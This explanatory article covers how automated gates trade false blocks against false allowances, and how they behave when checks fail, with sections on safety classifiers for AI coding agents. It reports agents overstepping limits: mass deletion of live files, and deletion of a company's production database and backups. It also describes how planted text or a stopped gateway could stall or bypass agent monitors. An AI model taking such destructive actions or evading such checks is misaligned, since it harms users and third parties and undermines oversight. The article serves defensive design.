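# Fail-closed and fail-open decision gates: trading false allowances against false blocks

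## What are the two mistakes a gate can make, and what sets the right balance?

An automated decision gate is a step in a computer system that either lets a case go ahead or stops it before it takes effect. The case may be a card payment, a post on a social network, a benefit claim or a command that a program is about to run. A gate can go wrong in two ways: it can let through something harmful, and it can stop something harmless. Tuning it to make fewer mistakes of one kind usually produces more of the other, so whoever runs it has to settle on a balance. The right balance depends on how well the available evidence separates harmful cases from harmless ones, on how rare the harmful ones are, and on what each mistake costs. (What a gate should do when no rule fits a case, or when a check crashes, is a separate choice that also shifts the balance.)

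### An agent that wants to delete files

AI coding agents, which use a language model to edit a developer's files and run commands on the developer's computer, provide an example. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a since-deleted Reddit post by a developer who had told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. One job was to clear out an old test folder that held 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, here the developer's live files. The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes. About 7,300 were due for deletion, and the other 48,218 were live. The story rests on one person's account, but it shows the difficulty of judging such commands, since clearing out a test folder is usually routine and a disastrous command can look much the same.

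A gate can sit between the agent and the disk. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch post for such a gate in its coding agent, describes a classifier that checks each action before it runs, looking for destructive ones such as mass file deletion. The classifier is an evaluator, meaning one check inside a gate. A fixed rule, a second language model or a person can also be an evaluator. An evaluator returns either a verdict or a concern score, which is a number for how worrying the case is.

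Treat "block" as the positive verdict, as a doctor treats "disease present". Four things can then happen to the deletion.

| | The deletion is harmful | The deletion is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate blocks it** | correct block (true positive) | false block (false positive) |
| **The gate allows it** | false allowance (false negative) | correct allowance (true negative) |

The false-allowance rate is the share of harmful cases that the gate allows. The false-block rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Each rate is calculated from one column of the table. The share of blocks that were mistaken is calculated from the top row, and it can be very different from either rate.

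Whether a deletion is harmful often depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are old lines of work in a code repository. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. If the user had explicitly asked to delete the server copies, the same command would have been harmless, and blocking it would have been a mistake. Any count of false allowances or false blocks therefore depends on someone's judgement about cases like this one.

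### Moving the threshold

A gate blocks every case whose concern score is at or above a threshold. Suppose harmless deletions score 3 on average and harmful ones 7, with the scores in each group spread around the average in a bell curve. Evaluator A is noisy, with a standard deviation of 2. Evaluator B has the same averages but works from better evidence, and its standard deviation is 1. These numbers are invented, but the error rates are calculated exactly from them.

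| Block at or above | A: false blocks | A: false allowances | B: false blocks | B: false allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 7% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 16% | 16% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 7% | 31% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 7 | 2.3% | 50% | under 0.01% | 50% |

In A's columns, one error rate rises whenever the other falls. No threshold gives A 2.3% on both, because its two groups of scores overlap and moving the threshold only changes which of the overlapping cases A gets wrong. B reaches 2.3% on both at a threshold of 5.

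Statisticians draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) describes the convention of plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, which for a gate are the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases blocked. A gate that blocks nothing sits at the bottom left corner, a gate that blocks everything sits at the top right, and a gate that decides at random lies somewhere on the straight diagonal between them. Evaluator A's curve bows above that diagonal. It catches 50% of harmful cases when it blocks 2.3% of harmless ones, 84% when it blocks 16%, and 93% when it blocks 31%. Changing the threshold moves the gate along its curve. Moving to a curve closer to the top left corner, where both errors vanish, requires a different evaluator or better evidence for the same one.

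For the test folder, the useful evidence would have been a list of which subfolders were really pointers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar change to the company's own gate, whose classifier now sees a repository's current state before it rules on a command that could discard unsaved work. Adding more text does not always help, though. When Anthropic also gave its classifier the agent's own messages and the output of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on a set of real overreaching actions, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced the verdict. Showing it only the commands gave the fewest false allowances, but the gate then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on the commands plus the user's messages.

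### Why a small false-block rate can mean mostly false blocks

To estimate how many mistakes a gate will make, an operator needs the base rate as well as the error rates. The base rate is the share of cases reaching the gate that are harmful.

Consider a gate with a 2% false-block rate and a 20% false-allowance rate that screens 1,000,000 cases, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. It catches 80 of the 100 harmful cases and misses 20. It also blocks 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless cases. That is about 250 false blocks for each catch, so about 0.4% of its blocks are correct. An engineer who reports that 98% of harmless cases pass and a user who complains that the gate is almost always wrong when it blocks something are both describing it accurately.

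Catching more of the harmful cases barely helps. Even if the gate caught all 100, it would still make 200 false blocks per catch. Cutting the original gate's false-block rate tenfold, to 0.2%, would bring the figure down to 25. If instead 1 case in 100 were harmful, the original gate would make only about 2.5 false blocks per catch with the same error rates.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), examined the same problem in software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were signs of an attack. Even a detector that caught every one of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Catching only 70% would lower that share to about 58%, while raising the false-alarm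 rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and he expected operators to learn to ignore them. There were no experiments on that in computer security at the time, so he relied on studies of plant control rooms, which suggested that people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

### What the two mistakes cost

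A gate that makes 250 false blocks per catch may still be worth using if each false block wastes ten seconds and each catch saves a company's database. To decide, we can assign a number to the harm from each mistake, C_block for a false block and C_allow for a false allowance.

Let p be the probability that a particular case is harmful, given everything the evaluator has seen. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_block. Allowing it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost of allowing is p × C_allow. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

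(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_allow,

and solving for p gives the rule: block when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_allow).

If a false allowance is ten times as harmful as a false block, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a thousand times as harmful, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the gate should stop an action that is 99.8% likely to be fine. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general form of the rule and similarly concluded that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) gives the threshold in the form above and compares it with the familiar cut-off of one half, which applies when the two mistakes are equally harmful.

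The rule determines whether the gate with 250 false blocks per catch is worth running. If a false block counts as one unit of harm, then at a ratio of 1:10, going without the gate does 100 × 10 = 1,000 units of harm. Running it does 19,998 units through false blocks and 200 through the 20 misses, about twenty times as much in total. At 1:1,000, going without the gate does 100,000 units of harm and running it does about 40,000. The break-even ratio is 1:250 because the gate makes 250 false blocks per catch.

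It also shows where to set the thresholds for evaluators A and B when 1 case in 10,000 is harmful. At a cost ratio of 1:1,000, A's best threshold is about 7.3, where it blocks 1.6% of harmless cases and misses 56% of harmful ones. At 1:10, its best threshold is near 12, where it blocks almost nothing and misses over 99% of harmful cases, so A is hardly worth using. B's best threshold at 1:1,000 is near 5.6, where it blocks 0.5% of harmless cases and misses 8% of harmful ones. Better evidence is most valuable when harm is rare, because a noisy evaluator must then either block very little or produce an overwhelming number of false blocks.

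The harm from a mistake can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's illustration, a bank loses $20 by annoying a legitimate customer, gains $20 by stopping a fraudster, earns 2% on a good payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only when fraud is more than 40% likely, but should refuse a $1,000 payment once the likelihood reaches just under 4%. The harm an AI agent can do varies in the same way. Anthropic's scale for grading harm by its agents runs from 0 for something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to the whole company. A single threshold for all of these actions would be too strict for the least harmful or too lax for the most harmful.

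The value of p must be a real probability of harm, and an evaluator's output may not be one. Suppose an evaluator outputs 90% after training on examples of which half were harmful. In live traffic, where 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence supports odds of 9 to 9,999, or about 0.09%. If a false allowance is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking is about 0.1%, so the gate should let the case through. Elkan proved the general correction, assuming that harmful and harmless cases each look the same in training as in use. Attackers who adapt to the gate will break that assumption.

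### When nobody can name the price

The cost rule's arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are often poor, and C_allow is the worst of them. When false allowances are much worse than false blocks, a tenfold error in C_allow changes the threshold by a factor of about ten, and few operators know the cost of a lost database that precisely. The rule is also harder to apply to irreversible losses. Expected cost makes sense for someone who will face many similar cases and can offset losses with gains, but a company that loses its only copy of its records may not survive long enough to do so. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because the threshold then falls to zero and the gate blocks everything.

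The two mistakes can also harm different people. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company making software for car rental firms. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. A gate that stopped the agent would have briefly delayed its user, but without one, strangers lost their bookings. Adding the harms from both mistakes into one total assumes that a loss to one person can be offset by a saving to another, an ethical judgment that the formula cannot supply.

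An older statistical method sets the balance without putting a number on the harm of each error. Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), looked for rules that would not be wrong too often in the long run. Recalling Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, they wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and the ethical views of the day. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the balance "must be left to the investigator". Their method caps one error rate and then picks, from all the rules that meet the cap, the one with the lowest rate of the other error. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) applies the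 method to classifiers. In its example of cancer diagnosis, this means keeping the share of cancer patients wrongly declared healthy below, say, 5% and accepting however many false alarms that requires.

An operator might cap false allowances at 1%. With evaluator B, that means blocking about 5% of harmless cases, but with evaluator A it means blocking 63%, and no one would leave such a gate switched on. *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015) shows how much worse a fixed cap can be than a threshold that weighs both errors. In its example, two bell curves overlap exactly as A's do. Holding one error at 5% leaves the other at 36%, for a total of 0.41 if the two are equally bad. Choosing the threshold to minimize that total gives 15.87% for each error and a total of 0.3174. An operator who picks a cap is therefore still trading one error against the other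 at some rate, without having examined that rate.

Proving that a gate respects a cap takes data too. *Imbalanced classification* warns that a threshold tuned to hit the cap exactly on test data has a fair chance of exceeding it in use, and describes a method that sets the threshold with a safety margin. Being 95% confident that a gate misses no more than 5% of harmful cases takes at least 59 harmful examples, even if the gate stops every one. A 1% cap takes at least 299. Anthropic had 52 real overreaching actions to test its gate on, because an example only exists once an agent has tried something dangerous in a real session and somebody has recorded it. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) offers another option for weak evaluators, which is to cap both error rates among the cases the classifier decides and let it leave the rest undecided. For a gate, the undecided cases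 would have to go to a slower reviewer or wait.

### How OpenAI priced the errors of its code reviewer

Companies rarely publish their reasoning about this balance. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, did so for an automated reviewer at OpenAI that reads proposed code changes and comments on likely bugs. It comments and does not block, so a false alarm costs a developer's attention and leaves the change free to proceed. The structure of the problem is otherwise the same. The team wanted comments that maximise

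P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Setting this to zero shows that a comment is worth making only when the probability that it is correct exceeds (C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm). This is the cost rule with an extra term, because somebody has to check every comment, including the correct ones. If a caught bug saves ten units and a false alarm wastes one, the threshold under the plain rule is 9%. Adding one unit for checking doubles it to 18%.

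The team chose to miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer spurious comments, reasoning that developers will bypass a noisy tool and it will then catch nothing. They call this balance an opinionated guess, and they let each project shift it with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to sharing as many findings as possible. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks that grade a model's code during training, because false alarms there don't reach a waiting developer. Over-sensitive checks are acceptable in that setting, and the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible.

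Better evidence helped here too. A reviewer that could open the whole repository and run the code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. In deployment, the main sign of whether the balance is right is how often developers change their code after a comment, which is 52.7% of the time. This rate is only a rough measure of whether the comments are correct, since a developer may act on a poor comment or ignore a good one, and it doesn't account for bugs the reviewer didn't comment on.

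### Why false blocks go uncounted

All these calculations need a count of both mistakes, but false blocks are harder to count than large false allowances. After the deletion at PocketOS, the founder published an account, contacted lawyers and told the public that the company was documenting everything. A false allowance of that size has a known date and victim, and it leads to an inquiry. A false block usually leaves little evidence because the action never ran, so nobody can observe that it would have been harmless, just as a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan. The person affected may shrug, try another route or give up, and the block looks the same in the log as a correct one.

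Vendors can mistake a gate's denial rate for a measure of its accuracy. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial by the gate, and offers this as evidence that the gate is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure shows that the gate blocks some actions, but not how many of those denials were right.

Some of the harm from false blocks occurs later and is attributed to other causes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers did when OpenAI's coding agent kept stopping for permission. Some switched to a mode with no enforced limits. A sizable minority wrote standing exceptions for every command that begins with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do. Others approved requests they did not understand. These developers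 were reacting more to constant prompts than to wrong verdicts, but a gate that keeps blocking harmless work invites the same response. If an agent then destroys something in the unguarded mode, the incident is blamed on the user's recklessness, and the false blocks that led the user to switch modes go unrecorded.

An operator can estimate some of the uncounted false blocks by running the gate over actions that people have already approved and counting how many it would have refused. Trębacz and colleagues measured usability this way. The method treats careless approvals as correct, and it misses requests that people had given up making. Developers can switch tools if a gate blocks them too often, so the vendor can lose users over false blocks, but a person whose benefit claim is blocked has no other welfare office to go to.

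When false blocks go uncounted, the threshold ends up too low. Suppose a false allowance does 100 times as much damage as a false block, so the gate should block any case with more than about a 1% probability of harm. If only one false block in ten is recorded, a false allowance appears to do 1,000 times as much damage, and the threshold drops to 0.1%. The gate then blocks every case with a probability of harm between 0.1% and 1%, which does more damage on average than allowing them, yet it looks well tuned in its own records.

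## What should a gate do when no rule applies or a check fails?

A threshold can only sort cases that an evaluator has scored. Some cases match none of a gate's rules, and sometimes an evaluator crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. The usual advice for unmatched cases is the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes as basing access on permission rather than exclusion. A gate built this way lists what it allows and refuses everything else.

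Their reason was that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to show up as a refusal, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to give access that nobody notices. Suppose an administrator lists the people who may open the payroll files and forgets a new payroll clerk. The clerk cannot work, complains the same morning, and the administrator corrects the list. If the list instead names the people who may not open the files, anyone the administrator forgets can read every salary, and normal office work does not reveal the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder also expected designers of large systems to give some objects too little thought, and they considered refusal the safer outcome for those.

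The argument for refusing by default is strongest where a wrongly refused person can complain to someone who will fix the list. It is weaker for a bank customer or benefit claimant, whose wrongful refusal may look correct in the log for years. Refusing by default also falsely blocks every harmless case that the rule-writers did not foresee, and an AI agent that writes its own commands constantly produces unforeseen cases.

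### The default and the failure mode

A gate's default applies when the gate is working but no rule covers the case. A default-deny gate blocks these cases, and a default-allow gate lets them through. A gate's failure mode applies when a check breaks. A fail-closed gate then blocks the case, and a fail-open gate allows it. The two choices are independent, and all four combinations exist. The name "fail-safe defaults" can be confusing because the principle is mainly about what a working gate does.

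| | Fail-closed | Fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| **Default-deny** | An AI agent's tool gate blocks any tool that no rule permits, and blocks every tool if it cannot identify the user | A badge-controlled door stays shut for unknown badges, and unlocks in a power cut |
| **Default-allow** | A spending gateway passes requests until a user reaches a cap, and blocks them if it cannot read its records | A browser accepts a certificate unless the issuer reports it revoked, and also accepts it if the issuer does not answer |

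The tool gate comes from Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents. Anthropic documents the spending gateway, which a company can place between its developers and the models they use.

Even if a gate refuses by default, its designer must still decide whether it should open or stay closed when it fails. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot open but people inside can use in an emergency. A magnetic lock that releases when the power fails follows similar reasoning. Admitting a stranger is the worse mistake on an ordinary day, but during a fire, which may well cut the power, trapping someone inside is worse.

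### What failing closed costs

Failing closed adds false blocks even if every evaluator is perfectly accurate. Suppose a gate needs answers from five evaluators, and each answers in time for 99.9% of cases. If they fail independently, all five answer for 0.999⁵ of cases, or 99.5%. The other 0.5% lack at least one answer, and a fail-closed gate blocks them all. On 1,000,000 cases, that is nearly 5,000 blocks that have nothing to do with what the cases contain. Five evaluators that answer 99% of the time would leave 4.9% of cases without a full set of answers. (Wrong verdicts build up in a similar way when any one evaluator can block.)

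If the failures are independent, a single retry removes almost all of these blocks, cutting the 0.5% to about 0.0005%. Often they are not independent. If all five evaluators run on one server that is down 0.1% of the time, only 0.1% of cases go unanswered, but those cases all fall within the roughly nine hours a year when the server is down, the gate blocks everything, and retrying is useless.

The rule that weighs the probability of harm against the severity of the two possible mistakes also applies when a gate has no answer. A failed check supplies no evidence about the case, so the best estimate of that probability is the base rate. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, failing closed blocks an average of 9,999 harmless cases for each harmful one, so it is worthwhile only if a false allowance is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false block. An operator who considers it 1,000 times as bad should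 let the unanswered cases through.

The same reasoning can favour failing closed for some actions and failing open for others within one gate. Wrongly allowing the deletion of a live database is far more harmful than wrongly allowing a file read, and the base rate of harm probably differs too. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent of harm, and an attacker can break that assumption.

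### When an attacker can cause the failure

The best-known example of failing open is how browsers check for revoked certificates. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke if a thief steals the secret key behind it. A browser can ask the issuer's server whether a certificate has been revoked. Browsers that ask have usually carried on when no answer came, a policy called soft-fail, because the servers sometimes go down and some networks block the query. To exploit a stolen key, however, the thief generally has to control part of the network between the user and the real site. A thief with that control can also block the query, so the browser accepts the revoked certificate.

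Suppose, as before, that the check fails for 0.5% of harmless cases, but that attackers can make it fail every time. If 100 of 1,000,000 cases are harmful, the check fails for about 5,000 harmless cases and all 100 harmful ones. The probability that a case with a failed check is harmful is then about 2%, roughly 200 times the base rate of 0.01%. If a false allowance is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking is about 0.1%, so the gate should now fail closed instead of open.

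Failing closed exposes a service to a different attacker, one who wants to shut it down. Overloading one required evaluator makes the gate block everyone, so the attacker doesn't have to take down the service directly. This can also happen without an attacker. In 2025, faults in Google Cloud's and Cloudflare's own checking systems caused wide outages.

Attackers can exploit an AI agent's gate whether it fails closed or open. Anthropic describes a failure in which text in a conversation triggers a separate safety filter, which then rejects the classifier's request to review an action. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, blocks the action, and retrying doesn't help because the same text triggers the filter again. Anyone who could plant such text where the classifier reads it could stall the agent. If the gate failed open instead, the same text would let actions through without the classifier's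 review. Anthropic removes command output and web page contents from Claude Code's requests to its classifier, which closes the most obvious route for planting such text.

The operator should therefore ask who could cause a failure and what they would want. Failing open is dangerous if an attacker only needs to get one harmful case through. An attacker who wants to stop the service can exploit a gate that fails closed, which is also dangerous when people depend on the service for something urgent.

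### What an error counts as among many rules

The designers of a gate with hundreds of rules must also decide how one broken rule affects the overall decision. XACML, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, distinguishes four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) and Indeterminate (the evaluation went wrong). OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), a committee draft, keeps the same four. An Indeterminate result can have a trivial cause. In version 3.0, one function expects exactly one value and returns Indeterminate if it finds none or several, for example when an employee's record lists two departments.

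A combining rule, which XACML calls a combining algorithm, turns the separate results into one. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms* describes deny-overrides, under which any Deny makes the whole result Deny. If there is no Deny, any Indeterminate makes the whole result Indeterminate. A Permit counts only if there is neither, so it cannot override a prohibition that the software failed to evaluate. Under permit-overrides, in Ping Identity's version, a single Permit makes the whole result Permit and the software stops evaluating.

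Two other combining rules, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny, never report an error. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* explains that they always return Permit or Deny, which hides the other two results. Deny-unless-permit refuses a request when the only relevant permission breaks, but it is less strict than it sounds because it ignores all prohibitions, broken or working, once any permission applies. The table compares the four rules with Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services.

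| Combining rule | A permission applies, but a prohibition breaks | The only permission breaks | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Cedar | Allow | Deny | Deny |

An Indeterminate result still doesn't settle whether to allow the action, and XACML leaves that choice to the program that enforces the decision. A deny-biased program allows the action only if the result is Permit, while a permit-biased one allows it unless the result is Deny. So the same rules can fail closed in one application and open in another.

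Implementations can also differ on when an error matters. In a 2002 draft of permit-overrides posted to an OASIS mailing list, a broken rule that could have permitted the request makes the result Indeterminate, because its Permit would have won. If the broken rule could only have denied the request, and another rule does deny it, the result is Deny, because the error could not have changed the outcome. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* preserves this distinction with separate Indeterminate values for rules that might have permitted, denied or done either. In Ping Identity's summary, any Indeterminate outranks a Deny, so a permit-biased program would allow a request that the 2002 draft blocks. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who wrote a formal version of XACML 3.0, complained that defining the standard in English paragraphs leads to misinterpretation.

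### Cedar and the prohibition that does not prohibit

Cedar's documentation gives its decision procedure in three steps. If any "forbid" policy is true for the request, the answer is Deny. Otherwise, if any "permit" policy is true, the answer is Allow. If neither is true, the answer is Deny. Cedar ignores any policy whose evaluation ends in an error. This behavior, called Skip, is the only error mode in its source code.

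Cedar's designers considered denying every request for which any policy causes an error. They rejected this because an application that worked well with 100 policies might refuse every request after someone added a faulty 101st. Cedar instead skips the faulty policy, which avoids that outage. Skipping a broken permission errs towards refusal, since the request then needs another permission to succeed, but skipping a broken prohibition removes its protection.

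The blog One Cloud Please shows how easily that can happen. One policy lets callers connect to a set of network endpoints. A second forbids connections to the admin endpoint unless a field called viaAdminNetwork is true. The application sets the field to true for callers on the admin network. The policy's author expected it to be false for everyone else, but the application leaves it out. When someone outside the admin network tries to connect to the admin endpoint, Cedar looks for the missing field, reports an error and skips the prohibition. The first policy still applies, so Cedar allows the connection. This is the worst case for failing open, because the check fails only for the callers it should stop.

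Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, the author could fix this by leaving the admin endpoint out of the general permission and writing a separate permission for callers whose viaAdminNetwork field is true. A missing field would then stop a permission from applying, rather than a prohibition, so outsiders would stay blocked. If the application fails to set the field for real administrators, they will be locked out and report it.

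Cedar also returns a list of the policies that failed, which an application can use to overrule an Allow, for instance whenever a failed policy was a prohibition. This need not bring back the problem of the 101st policy, because Cedar first checks whether a policy concerns this user, action and resource, and that step cannot fail. A broken prohibition on the admin endpoint would block only connections to that endpoint. Cedar's security guidance also recommends checking policies against a schema, a description of the expected data, before using them. This check catches references to optional fields that may be missing, so it would have exposed the mistake in the admin policy, provided that the schema described the field correctly.

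### Between blocking everything and allowing everything

A gate that loses one evaluator usually has other evidence to use, and the simplest option is to keep applying the last rules that worked. If the service that supplies the rules goes down, the gate's saved copy will be wrong only about what has changed since it was saved. For example, it would still admit an employee who has since been dismissed and block one who has since been hired. An operator can limit these errors by setting an age at which the copy expires. The same method handles a faulty update, since a gate can test new rules before loading them and keep the old ones if the test fails. Browser makers have partly adopted this approach by sending browsers lists of revoked certificates in advance, so an attacker gains much less by blocking a revocation check at the moment of connection.

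A second option is to fall back on a simpler check, which can be worth having even if it isn't very accurate. In the invented deletion example, evaluator A is noisier than evaluator B. Suppose the gate normally relies on B, 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, and a false allowance is 1,000 times as bad as a false block. Each evaluator uses the best threshold for those figures.

| What the gate does | Harmless cases blocked, per million cases | Harmful cases allowed | Total harm (false block = 1) |
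|---|---|---|---|
| Uses B as normal | about 4,700 | 8 | about 13,000 |
| B fails; falls back on A | about 15,800 | 56 | about 72,000 |
| B fails; allows everything | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| B fails; blocks everything | 999,900 | 0 | 999,900 |

A misses more than half of the harmful deletions, but using it still does less harm than either extreme. The backup must still work after whatever stopped the main check. If A runs on the same server as B, or fails on the same malformed input, the last two rows are the only choices left.

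Operators can also allow cases up to a limit. Shops have long accepted small card payments when the terminal cannot reach the bank. Under the figures in Elkan's bank example, if 5% of the payments that arrive during an outage are fraudulent, the bank should accept those under about $580 and refuse larger ones. The bank also needs to limit the total for each card, because a thief could make many purchases just below the limit for a single payment. Similarly, a gate on an AI agent can let reversible actions continue and hold the rest.

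### What current products do

Products that screen AI systems have adopted opposite failure modes, sometimes under confusing names. The security company Mend publishes a library of guardrails, which check the text going into or out of a language model. Mend's *Error handling* calls the default mode "fail-safe", a term Saltzer and Schroeder used for refusing, but in this mode a request can continue after a guardrail crashes. The library marks the result as a failed execution but also records that no enforcement was triggered. An application that reads only the enforcement field cannot tell an unexamined request from a clean one. A strict mode raises an error instead, so that the application can stop the request.

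Cisco's DefenseClaw, which screens the actions of coding agents, distinguishes between a decision gateway that can't be reached and one that sends an unusable reply, such as garbled data or a message with no verdict. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, each kind of failure has its own setting, and both fail open by default, with a warning to the user. Cisco reasons that stopping a developer's tool because a background process is restarting does more harm than a brief gap in screening, whereas an unusable reply probably means a faulty configuration that needs fixing. It recommends failing open in both cases on laptops and build servers, blocking only on unusable replies in strict production systems, and blocking in both cases in regulated systems that several customers share.

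These recommendations make sense if failures are accidental. They offer less protection against an agent or intruder able to stop the gateway, because stopping it removes the check under the default settings. Cisco also warns in its documentation about an older setting with the same name, "fail mode". Operators can still set it to "closed" in the configuration editor, but this doesn't change how the scripts that screen the agent's actions handle a failure. An operator can learn which way a gate fails only by breaking a check on purpose and watching what happens.

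In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a second agent reviews actions that would cross the first agent's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the first agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. After a denial, the agent must not seek the same result by another route and must find a safer alternative or ask the user. An agent that confuses the two may abandon legitimate work after a timeout or keep retrying a dangerous action after a denial.

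Claude Code mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic, the company's servers can check actions as part of the agent's ordinary requests. If the server doesn't review a session, Claude Code instead sends its own requests to a classifier. If the server fails to return an expected verdict on an action, perhaps because the check timed out or the reply broke off, Claude Code blocks the action. After ten replies in a row with missing verdicts, it stops the agent's turn. The agent can still read files and make most edits inside the project folder during an outage, because these actions don't need the classifier. Fixed rules that deny particular actions also still apply.

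Claude Code makes exceptions when a person can decide or when refusing would achieve little. If a conversation is too long for the classifier request and the program cannot shorten it, a user at the keyboard gets an ordinary permission prompt. If a helper agent finishes while the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a note to verify the work first. The helper has already acted by then, so withholding the report would not undo anything.

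In earlier versions, failing closed sometimes blocked actions that the classifier had not judged. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login made every request to the classifier fail, and auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check until the login was renewed. Before version 2.1.225, when the safety filter refused the classifier's request, the agent received the same message as for a real denial, and the refusal counted towards the limit at which the gate pauses. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the list of recent denials omits actions blocked because the classifier's reply was unreadable or the filter refused the request, so a user who judges the gate by that list will miss these blocks.

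### What standards and law require

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks web application security risks, lists failing open under "mishandling of exceptional conditions", the tenth category in its 2025 Top 10. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has separate controls for the default and for failure. At network boundaries, one control calls for denying traffic by default and allowing only exceptions, and another calls for preventing an insecure state when a boundary device fails. A third control requires a system to fail in a known state, but lets each organisation specify that state and the failures that lead to it.

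Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to do this. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. OWASP and NIST set no error rates either. If a gate blocks 5% of harmless cases because its evaluators time out, that rate alone would not breach any of the three.

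## How do error rates change when several evaluators are combined?

A gate with several evaluators needs a rule for combining their decisions even when every check works, because the evaluators will sometimes disagree. The simplest rules count objections. The any-block rule blocks a case if at least one evaluator objects, and the unanimous-block rule blocks it only if all of them do. The k-of-n rule blocks a case if at least k of the n evaluators object, so the any-block rule is the same as k = 1 and the unanimous-block rule is the same as k = n.

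### Counting objections

Suppose each evaluator objects to a share f of harmless cases and misses a share m of harmful ones, and that their errors are independent given whether the case is harmful. If a deletion is harmless, for example, the second evaluator objects with probability f whether or not the first did. Real evaluators often break this assumption, particularly if they run on the same language model, and the formulas below are then too optimistic.

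The probability that exactly j evaluators object to a harmless case is C(n, j) × f^j × (1 − f)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j evaluators out of n. Adding up the outcomes with k or more objections gives the gate's false-block rate:

false-block rate = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × f^j × (1 − f)^(n − j).

A harmful case gets through if fewer than k evaluators object, and each one objects with probability 1 − m:

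false-allowance rate = sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(n, j) × (1 − m)^j × m^(n − j).

For the any-block rule, the two formulas simplify to 1 − (1 − f)^n and m^n. For the unanimous-block rule, they become f^n and 1 − (1 − m)^n.

This example uses five evaluators that each falsely block 2% of harmless cases and falsely allow 20% of harmful ones, the same rates as the single gate that made 250 false blocks per catch. The last two columns apply the rates to 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful.

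| Combining rule | False-block rate | False-allowance rate | Harmless cases blocked | Harmful cases allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 2% | 20% | 19,998 | 20 |
| Any-block (one of five) | 9.6% | 0.03% | about 96,000 | 0.03 |
| Two of five | 0.38% | 0.67% | about 3,800 | 0.7 |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 5.8% | about 78 | 5.8 |
| Four of five | 0.0001% | 26% | about 1 | 26 |
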